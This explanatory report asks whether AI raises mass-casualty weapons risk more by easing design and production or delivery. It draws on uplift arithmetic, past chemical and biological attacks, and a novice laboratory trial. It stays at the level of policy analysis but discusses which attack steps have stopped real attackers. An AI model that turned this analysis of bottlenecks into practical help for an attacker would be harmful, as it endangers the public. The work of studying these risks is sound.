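# Design or Delivery: Where AI Adds Most to the Risk of Mass-Casualty Weapons

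## What does it mean to call design or delivery the bottleneck?

A mass-casualty weapon can kill or injure very large numbers of people in one attack. The term covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as conventional weapons that can do harm on that scale. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and terrorist attacks with biological weapons have been very rare. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, the most common explanation is that the technical work is hard and therefore few people try.

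Artificial intelligence could make more than one part of the work easier. A general-purpose chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure. A biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, genomes or other molecules, can suggest changes to a natural toxin. Other software can steer a drone. Developers already treat help in the laboratory as a concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

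To kill many people, an attacker has to make a weapon and deliver it. The bottleneck is the step that most limits success, so making that step easier raises the risk most. Whether AI adds more danger by helping to make weapons or by helping to deliver them depends on which step is the bottleneck. That varies with the attacker and, less obviously, with the arithmetic used to combine the steps.

### From intent to harm

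An attacker who has formed the intent faces four tasks. Design means deciding what agent (the harmful chemical, toxin or pathogen in the weapon) to make, which includes altering a known agent or devising a new one. Production is the physical work of obtaining or making the agent. Delivery gets the weapon or agent to its intended victims. Targeting is the software side of delivery, which involves finding, choosing and tracking whom or what to strike. The work each task takes varies a great deal between weapons. An attacker who uses a well-known agent has hardly any design to do, and a disease that passes from person to person needs hardly any targeting.

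Researchers divide the chain at different points. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use six stages for a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws one main line between "Planning and Design" and "Physical Execution", where a plan becomes a physical object. Release follows, and then possible spread. Batalis adds that every such chain is a simplification, because real projects backtrack and repeat steps.

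In public debate, the word "design" tends to cover production as well. Batalis's planning phase already includes searching for laboratory protocols, which is a step towards making something. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They judge that ESM3, a biological design tool that proposes proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in their version of the chain, including "Build" and "Weaponisation". They call this a subjective judgement about plausibility, and it is not based on any trial with users.

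The developers' own policies don't clearly separate design from delivery either. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, and Anterola and colleagues set the wordings side by side. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns help that lets novices "create" known threats. Anthropic's lower threshold also covers use, since it concerns help to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. Both are mostly about known agents, so they barely cover design in the strict sense. The upper thresholds do cover it. OpenAI's, for instance, concerns an expert developing a novel threat.

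It matters whether "design" includes production, because knowing how to make a weapon is far from being able to make one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using AI to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out at the bench, especially for people without relevant expertise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a set of model tests that follows a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, likewise identifies technical execution during the build phase as often the main barrier. So if "design" means everything up to the finished agent, the claim that design is the bottleneck may be true only because production is hard, and it could be false if "design" excludes production.

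### Uplift over what, and for whom

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. An uplift study has some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. The result depends on what the AI is compared with as well as on the AI itself. In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 20% complete it with a new model, so the new model doubles the success rate. But if 19% can already complete the task with a free model released last year, the new model adds only one percentage point.

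Developers have not settled on one baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, according to Anterola and colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework, whose standard is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and criticizes the developer for not saying how much uplift is material. Uplift measured against 2021 tools grows as models improve, but a baseline of whatever is publicly available rises with the models, so measured uplift can stay small for years while the absolute level of help increases.

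Marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it, presents the same difficulty for harm as for performance. People also use the term for the risk added by a single release, compared with the other models and tools already in circulation. They do this especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison because a model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk, and notes that most evaluations still do not make it systematically. Bengio and colleagues point out that judging each release this way can hide how small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, each looks tolerable by itself, but the total risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level.

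The bottleneck also depends on the user. A novice may lack nearly every skill needed. A trained scientist has the laboratory skill but perhaps no idea how to run a covert operation, and an armed group may have the reverse. A state can hire people with either skill. Righetti gives estimates for lone attackers and very small groups, comparing the present with a future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan the operation. Among roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the share able to make a virus in a laboratory rises from about 20% to 40%. Among some 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, it rises from about 1% to 11%. The first group would gain 30,000 capable people and the second two million. These shares are Righetti's own judgements about a hypothetical system, not measurements,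 but they show why so much of the argument concerns novices, a very large group few of whom have the ability now.

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson modelled attackers whose power follows a power-law distribution, with very many weak actors and a few strong ones. When the chain of steps is long, a biological attack is still most likely to come from a powerful actor, despite the greater number of weak ones, because weak actors almost never complete every step. As the chain gets shorter, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. AI that lets people skip steps would therefore change who is likely to attack, as well as how likely an attack is.

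Novices also do not necessarily gain the most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) studied computer crime, where there are real incidents to learn from. It estimated risk with AI as a multiple of risk without it for a range of attackers, and found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the size of the increase.

### Two ways to combine the steps

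The usual model of an attack multiplies. If an attacker must complete k steps, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of completing each one given success at all the earlier ones, then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

is the chance that the whole attack succeeds. In the rival model the weakest step alone sets the limit, so that P is simply the smallest of the step chances, as the narrowest stretch of a pipe sets the flow.

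An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which step is called the bottleneck. Suppose production succeeds 5% of the time and delivery 50% of the time, ignoring all other factors.

| Change | Overall success if steps multiply | Overall success if the weakest step sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (production 5%, delivery 50%) | 2.5% | 5% |
| Production doubles to 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Delivery doubles to 100% | 5% | 5% |
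| Both double | 10% | 10% |
| Production becomes certain | 50% | 50% |

If the steps multiply, doubling either one doubles the total, from 2.5% to 5%. There is no privileged step, and somebody who calls production "the bottleneck" is really talking about headroom. A step that works with probability p can improve at most 1/p times over. Delivery, at 50%, can only double, and then it is finished; production could rise twentyfold. The same point shows up in percentage points. Five extra points on production double the chance of a successful attack, while five extra points on delivery lift it from 2.5% to 2.75%. (Whether five points cost the same effort in both places is a separate matter, on which the arithmetic is silent.)

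If the weakest step sets the limit, better delivery changes nothing while production is below 50%, because production is the weaker step. Once production reaches 50%, delivery limits the result.

The bottleneck can also differ between users. In another invented example, a trained scientist might succeed at production 60% of the time and at delivery 10% of the time. In the multiplying model, the overall chance is 6%. Flawless help with production would raise it to 10%, while flawless help with delivery would raise it to 60%.

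The two models are less opposed than they look, because they can be treated as different assumptions about how closely skill at one step tracks skill at another. Suppose half of all would-be attackers can manage delivery and only 5% can manage production. If the same ranking of ability applies to both steps, everyone in that 5% can also manage delivery, so 5% succeed overall. Better help with delivery then reaches only people who have nothing to deliver, as in the weakest-step model. If skill at production is unrelated to skill at delivery, only half of the 5% succeed, which gives the product of the two shares, 2.5%. If the skills are partly related, the result lies in between.

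Sandberg and Nelson's mathematics is close to the weakest-step view, because when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success. But many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single hard step now blocks every attempt, or that removing one would make attempts certain to succeed. They preferred to compare the steps to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer stops some attackers but has holes. On that view, the concern is AI that widens the holes in several layers at once, since the effects multiply.

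Peppin and colleagues argued, in a related dispute about biological design tools, that such tools would need to affect the chain as a whole before they added meaningfully to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues answer with Sandberg and Nelson's result that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. Both sides have a point, and the product formula helps show where each is right. Anterola and colleagues suggest that large uplift in the informational steps may not raise overall success much while the physical steps stay very hard. That is right in absolute terms, but tripling the chance of success at an early step still triples the overall chance, however small the other factors are. Even when an event is very unlikely, tripling its chance can be worth worrying about if the death toll would be enormous. The better reason for calm about the informational steps is that AI may have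 little room left to improve them, since Anterola and colleagues judge that its help with ideation is already near its ceiling.

They also warn against treating the physical barriers as permanent, since laboratory automation may be wearing them down.

### What the models leave out

Both models give only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is that chance, and h is the harm a successful attempt causes.

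Including the harm term changes the conclusion of the worked example. Better delivery could "only double" the chance of success there because the example counted success as yes or no. But a release that harms ten people and one that harms a thousand may both count as successes, and the difference between them is largely delivery. Better delivery might leave P unchanged and multiply h a hundredfold. On the design side, a more harmful agent could do the same. Success rates alone therefore can't establish that production is the bottleneck, because they leave out the amount of harm, which may matter more than the success rate for agents that do not spread from person to person.

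People seldom try what they expect to fail at, so AI that makes an attack look feasible may also bring in new attackers, even before it makes them competent. To account for this, the AI scenario in Righetti's model doubles the share of capable bachelor's graduates who would try in a given year, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, but keeps the share among those with doctorates the same.

Dependence between steps is harder to handle. Anterola and colleagues define the chance of success at each step given success at the earlier steps and the type of attacker, which in principle accounts for shared skill. In practice, researchers cannot estimate the chance of success at delivery from a random sample of people, because those who reach that step are a select group. AI adds a new source of dependence, because the same assistant may help at every step or refuse at every step.

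A single step may also offer several routes. If an attacker has two independent ways to deliver an agent and each works 30% of the time (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Anterola and colleagues think both acquisition and delivery offer several routes, so a model with one number for each will understate the risk. They concede that the extent to which the routes substitute for one another is a contested expert judgement, and it probably differs by type of attacker.

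Attackers can also choose a different weapon if the first proves too hard. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a US National Academies review of the American government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, concluded that probabilistic event trees, the elaborate version of the multiplying model, are not enough by themselves to model terrorism. The simple models are still useful for showing which assumption drives a conclusion, but they are much less useful as forecasts.

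### Contagion and drones

Contagious disease is one of two kinds of weapon that do not fit well into the division between making and delivering. A chemical or a toxin has to reach each victim, but once a contagious pathogen has taken hold, the victims spread it themselves. Most of the delivery problem then becomes the question of whether the outbreak takes off. Righetti models this separately, with a central estimate of about 20% for each attack, and adds a further term for deaths if it does. Whether an outbreak takes off depends partly on the agent, so a good part of what would be a delivery problem for a toxin is a design problem for a pathogen. This is one reason why people who worry mainly about pandemics and people who worry mainly about chemical attacks can disagree about which of the same AI system's abilities is dangerous.

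Armed drones also blur the line between design and delivery, because the delivery system is itself the weapon. A drone may carry an ordinary explosive, which leaves no agent to design, so AI can help mostly with steering and targeting. A single small drone does not cause mass casualties, so the risk depends on how many drones an attacker can use and how many reach their targets. AI that steers drones affects both delivery and the number of attempts, a combination the worked example does not cover.

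### Why real numbers are scarce

Measured figures would be better than invented ones, but legal and safety concerns make them hard to obtain. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI help with weapons, or who publish their findings, may unintentionally break national security laws or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. The findings can also be information hazards, meaning they are harmful to share. A realistic uplift study of weapon-making would have to let people try to make a weapon, and a detailed report of which kind of help worked best would be most useful to people who want to make one.

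Researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria, and infer the weapons risk from the results. Much of the other relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, is classified, and some developers publish their results in little detail or withhold them. Bengio and colleagues add that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones.

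These limits affect the evidence on delivery more than the evidence on production. The stand-ins that Bengio and colleagues mention are laboratory tasks, which relate to production. It is much harder to think of a harmless, realistic stand-in for releasing an agent among people, and Anterola and colleagues, who reviewed each of the available biological tests, found none designed specifically to measure delivery. A shortage of evidence that AI helps with delivery is therefore weak evidence that it does not. They add that sophisticated modern attempts at biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check experts' step-by-step forecasts against what happened. The few attacks that did take place, most of them well before modern AI, remain the only direct record of where real attackers got stuck.

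## Where did past chemical and biological attacks fail?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both biological and chemical weapons within a few years, with the same leaders and money, and only the chemical weapons killed anyone. No other case allows such a direct comparison. The case is also unusually well documented, because Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, which is often called the Danzig study.

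Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a brief that draws on the study, reports that nobody seems to have questioned the members in detail about their biological programme before then. Japanese investigators were more interested in the weapons that had hurt people. The account of the biological programme therefore relies on memories more than a decade old, some from people on death row.

### Aum's two programmes

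By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties. According to Peter Bergen's 2026 review of the history of such attacks in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, it also had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and recruited among Japan's best-educated young people. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Neither specialised in bacteria, the expertise the programme needed.

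In 1990 the cult released material that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin at several sites, including the area around the Japanese parliament. In 1993 it tried again, mainly with anthrax. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Neighbours complained about one of the releases and the police took samples, but they did not test them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway two years later.

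Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed at the start of production, because it never obtained an agent that could hurt anyone. But Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, because other hurdles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had obtained one. Bleek ranks obtaining an agent as the greatest hurdle to bioterrorism and dissemination as the second, and complains that popular discussion tends to forget dissemination.

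Aum's chemical programme ran alongside its biological one and eventually replaced it. The group made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it on several occasions, including in 1994. In its best-known attack, on 20 March 1995, members released sarin in the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured.

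Aum had a working chemical agent and released it in a crowded, enclosed place. The low death toll could equally have come from a poor agent, a poor release or both. The toll alone therefore does not establish Bergen's view that Aum failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction, which would point to a failure in production.

Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the kind of skill each required. Growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a properly trained person can make a chemical agent from written instructions. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a report on the study's launch at the Center for a New American Security, concludes that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

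### Chlorine and mustard in Iraq and Syria

Al-Qaeda in Iraq skipped most of production by using chlorine, which is widely available in the region because water-treatment plants use it. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, count about 20 of the group's chlorine bombings between late 2006 and mid-2007, one of which exposed as many as 300 civilians. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Industrial Chemicals as Weapons* reports that UN inspectors counted at least 10 by the start of June 2007, with dozens of civilian deaths.

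The chlorine probably killed few of the victims. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that people were dying in the blasts and nobody was dying from the gas. This is the clearest case of failure at delivery, since the attackers had as much of a working agent as they could buy or steal. The test is imperfect, because chlorine is a much weaker agent than sarin and choosing an agent is part of design. The campaign also ended partly because American forces killed or captured many of the people behind it. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley think the Iraqi government may also have cut off the supply of chlorine.

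The group's successor, the Islamic State, had far more resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Like its predecessor, it used chlorine, but between 2015 and 2017 it also made sulphur mustard, a chemical warfare agent that armies used in the First World War. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) describes the Islamic State as the first non-state group to develop a banned agent and combine it with a projectile.

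Yet Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, who found possibly 37 chemical attacks of all kinds in Iraq and Syria, could confirm only one death and 39 probable injuries from mustard. They warn that the casualty figures are incomplete. UN investigators later identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks, according to the American Society of International Law. "Victims" is a much wider category than deaths, but the investigators also found that a single attack, on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, had killed and injured civilians, according to the Arms Control Association. The one confirmed death is therefore best treated as a minimum. Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because courts anywhere in the world have rarely tried a non-state group's use of chemical weapons, as the head of the UN team told UN News in *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical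 weapons use*.

Analysts see weaknesses at more than one step. Bergen points to production, because the group's mustard gas was worse than what First World War armies had. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley note that the group's delivery methods were generally unsophisticated and did not visibly improve, whereas al-Qaeda in Iraq had refined its methods over a few months.

They also raise the possibility that the leadership was never very interested in chemical weapons. They reviewed more than 80 issues of the group's publications, which boasted of even minor battlefield successes, and found no mention of chemical weapons in the issues published around the time of 16 of the attacks. Production seems to have ended when the group lost the city of Mosul in 2017. The group needed a captured city to do a modest amount of harm, so a small cell could not easily follow its example.

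### Ricin plots and the anthrax letters

Ricin, a toxin from castor beans, attracts people with few resources. Bergen lists an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor in Gujarat in 2025 with links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. None of them deployed a weapon. Bergen thinks they would have been disappointed by ricin anyway, because delivering it takes real expertise. That may well be right, but these plots are not evidence for it, because when the police step in before delivery, nobody learns which step would have stopped the plotter.

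The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government and had access to secure laboratories, was solely responsible. If so, the attacker already had the knowledge, equipment and pathogen that Aum lacked. A handful of letters to prominent people doesn't look much like an attempt to kill as many people as possible, but if that was the aim, the delivery method kept the toll low.

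| Case | Resources and expertise | Known deaths | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological, 1990–1993 | Rich cult; scientists, but no specialist in bacteria | None | Production |
| Aum, sarin, 1994–1995 | Same cult; a working agent | 13 in the Tokyo subway, others earlier | Production, delivery or both |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, chlorine, 2006–2007 | Insurgent group; an industrial chemical | Dozens, few if any from the gas | Delivery |
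| Islamic State, mustard, 2015–2017 | Territory, taxes, some 30,000 fighters | 1 confirmed, probably more | Production and delivery |
| Ricin plots, 2003, 2018, 2025 | Individuals with links to larger groups | None | Stopped before delivery |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Government expert with a secure laboratory | 5 | Delivery, if mass killing was the aim |

### No good agent, or no good way to deliver it?

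One reading of this history is that attackers could obtain something harmful but not deliver it well. The chlorine bombs fit that reading best, and the sarin and mustard attacks fit it partly. If it is right in general, the most dangerous thing AI could do is help with delivery.

The rival explanation is that most attackers failed before delivery, because of poor production, bad organisation and a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. On this view, most attackers never had anything worth delivering, so there have been hardly any fair tests of delivery. The best-known advocate of this view is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose 2014 book *Barriers to bioweapons* draws on archives and on interviews with scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. The book identifies lack of access to specialised knowledge as the greatest barrier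 to making biological weapons.

Pathogens are alive. They change and react to how people handle them, so a written protocol leaves out much of what a worker needs. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes two kinds of tacit knowledge. The first could be put into words, but in practice people notice it and pass it on only when they meet. The second can't be put into words, and newcomers pick it up through long collaboration. Nuclear weapons work has had the same problem. After American specialists retired following the Cold War, the government had trouble and extra expense reproducing a material for its Trident missile warheads that it had made before.

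If tacit knowledge is held by groups of people, anything that breaks up a group destroys some of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites. Aum had similar setbacks when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security.

Secrecy also hinders weapons programmes more generally, because it keeps people from sharing what they learn. The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), another review of the book, contrasts the relatively open American programme before 1969 with the Soviet programme after 1972, where compartmentalization kept scientists from sharing skills and some faked results to avoid punishment. More money did not solve these problems. The Soviet programme expanded enormously in its last two decades but, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley,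 still failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents.

These problems are worse in terrorist groups, which choose people for loyalty, have to hide, and tend to have leaders who don't welcome bad news. In 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed.

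The reviewers in the roundtable mostly admire the book, but Jacques Hymans, a scholar of nuclear proliferation, objects that it never settles what counts as success. Much of the trouble in the American and Soviet programmes came from trying to satisfy armies, which want weapons with predictable effects that spare their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill a lot of people has no such requirements. Hymans estimates that the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have killed tens of thousands in other conditions. The programme kept struggling to produce a proper battlefield weapon for years afterwards, but Hymans does not find that very reassuring.

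Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon. The book defines a biological weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, so the weapon includes a means of delivery that leaves the agent intact. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum failed at earlier stages.

The definition is reasonable, but Hymans's point still holds under it. Sverdlovsk involved a large state facility that already had a large quantity of a lethal agent, and an organisation in that position may be closer to causing a catastrophe than the history of military programmes suggests. Sverdlovsk doesn't show what a cult could do, because a cult would first have to obtain the agent in quantity, which is the hard part.

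The definition also explains some of the disagreement about delivery. If a weapon includes its means of delivery, someone who says that "making" the weapon is the barrier may be thinking of delivery problems. Alex Spelling, another of the reviewers, reads the book as arguing that some agents are not very expensive or very difficult to acquire, and that the real difficulty is turning them into weapons and finding a suitable way to deliver them. Lynn Eden, who introduces the same roundtable, describes the book as being about the difficulty of manufacture, which is also a fair description.

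The two readings conflict much less once the cases are sorted by type of agent. The delivery reading is based mainly on chemical attacks, where people bought, stole or made an agent that worked to some degree. The production reading is based on biological programmes such as Aum's, which probably never had a harmful agent. No knowledge of delivery would have made Aum's biological attacks lethal, so they are a clear example of the weakest-step model. The anthrax letters are the exception among the biological cases, because a government had already solved production for the person who sent them.

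AI help with laboratory work would have addressed the step where Aum's biologists failed. It would have helped the chlorine bombers little, and if the FBI is right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender already had the laboratory skills.

### How much can so few cases show?

A handful of famous attacks is a poor sample. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the fullest list available for this report, a public database at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals, mostly with ideological motives, pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. In the other 309, the plotters gave up or the authorities intervened before an attack. An earlier version, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN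 and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, sorted events more finely into attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots".

These categories show how far each plot got, but not why it stopped. A plot that ended in an arrest could have been a month from success or hopeless from the start. More than half of the events ended before an attack, which is consistent with production being hard but also with good police work.

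Binder counts 546 people known to have died from the agents themselves over the whole period, just under two per attack. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone this way. Most of the attacks and attempts involved chemical agents, and only 28 involved biological ones. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin rather than a living pathogen.

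Twenty-eight attempts without a catastrophe do little to establish that the risk per attempt is low. If every attempt had the same chance p of causing mass casualties, the chance that n attempts in a row would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p were 10%, all 28 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty.

Most of the 28 were not serious attempts at mass killing, either. Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and release an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters. With n = 2, p could be as high as 78% on the same test. Nobody believes p is that high, but almost all the reason for doubt comes from knowing how hard the work is, rather than from the count of past failures.

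The counts are also too low, by an unknown amount. START's researchers used only public sources, and for 28 of the attacks they could not establish how many people the agent had killed. Reporting also varies widely between countries. Of the 24 events in the database from China, 22 are from 1998, when the government reported a series by one group. The United States has the most events of any country, and Binder suspects that a companion database names so many American perpetrators largely because American courts are open.

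That companion database also includes people whom the literature on terrorism tends to leave out. It lists 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with such agents, 203 in all. All 12 were criminals with no ideological cause, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. They killed an average of 17 people each without much expertise, which suggests that expertise is not always the barrier. However, nothing in the figures suggests that they could have killed thousands.

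The expertise of plotters in general is hard to judge. Binder concludes that they usually lack significant chemical or biological skills. But education level is unknown for 393 of the 541 people listed, and about seven in ten of the other 148 had at least some university education. A degree is also a poor measure of laboratory skill, as the case of Aum's virologist shows.

Perhaps the largest gap concerns attacks that nobody attempted. Most people who want to kill choose guns, bombs or vehicles, and some first consider a more exotic weapon. Of the 32 plots in START's database that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 turned into plots with conventional weapons. There may be many more cases, because someone investigating a bombing has little reason to ask whether the bomber once read about toxins.

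Bergen explains the preference by comparing the anthrax letters with the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The letters killed 5 people and, according to the FBI, were the work of one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at Pulse, about ten times as many.

This is a persuasive account of why terrorists keep to familiar methods. It is a weaker guide to the worst case, partly because the letters may not have been meant to kill as many people as possible, and partly because neither attack used a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

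Public warnings can also affect how many people try. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader at the time, wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. After repeated failures, Shoko Asahara, Aum's leader, came to suspect that the American warnings were a trick to make groups like Aum waste their time.

Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer in the Eden and colleagues roundtable, half-seriously suggests letting groups waste their effort on these weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a group that fails in one setting may succeed in another, and that leaving it alone gives it the stability it needs to learn. Aum's history supports that answer, since the group failed with biological weapons for years, kept trying, and eventually killed people with sarin.

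### Bergen on what AI changes

Bergen has argued that fears of terrorists with such weapons were overblown for a quarter of a century, but now thinks that AI and synthetic biology may change that. Bergen says the barriers used to be very high, but terrorists, who are often well educated, will now probably be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. Bergen finds the current warnings more credible than those before the Iraq war because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians.

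That last argument is not strong. People who run AI companies know their systems well, but they are not experts on terrorism, and they have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful. Bergen's technical evidence deserves more weight. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Four years earlier, researchers had shown that a drug-discovery model could generate thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. Bergen immediately adds a caution from the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who pointed out that a list of chemicals does not guarantee that anyone could make them or that they would work.

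Both of those examples concern design, but none of the attackers described above failed because they lacked a new agent. Aum, the Islamic State and the ricin plotters all chose agents that had been well known for decades. Better design might still matter if the attacker were a capable state, or if a new agent were easier to make or deliver than the old ones, but it would not have removed the obstacles that stopped these groups.

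Bergen also acknowledges that making entirely new viruses remains highly complex and takes special laboratories, and that terrorists tend to prefer accessible, reliable technology. They do adopt new tools in time, and former Boko Haram members have described using AI to plan attacks, though not with weapons of this kind.

In June 2026, industry leaders warned that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. This is the article's most directly relevant evidence on past failures, because Aum's biological programme broke down in the laboratory. But written questions can only test knowledge that has been put into words, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's central argument is that written protocols leave out the decisive part. An AI system that watches a beginner's mistakes and suggests corrections might supply some of that missing knowledge,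 but attacks that took place before such systems existed cannot show whether it would.

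## Does AI help novices do the laboratory work?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI can stand in for laboratory experience. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners access to a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. About half of them had only the internet to learn from, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the time. Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI study of bioterrorism, is one of the trial's two senior authors.

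Before the trial, public research on AI and biological weapons had mostly tested planning. In 2024 the research organisation RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In the same year OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about creating a biological threat. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but the differences could have been due to chance. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used much weaker models than today's and involved no laboratory work.

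### The Active Site trial

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The safety classifiers that the developers use to catch dangerous questions were off, so they cannot explain a weak result. Everyone took a four-hour class in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

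The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a larger piece (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a virus. The virus was harmless and could not multiply by itself, and the organisers chose unrelated materials for each task so that nobody could build anything dangerous by completing them all. Participants also did a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring RNA.

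Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out what the machines did and pick materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Success rates on the individual tasks varied a great deal. Most of those rates come from Active Site's summary of the trial.

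| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Cell culture is the best single sign that AI helped. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is slightly less reliable because the random assignment covered all participants, not just those who kept attending.

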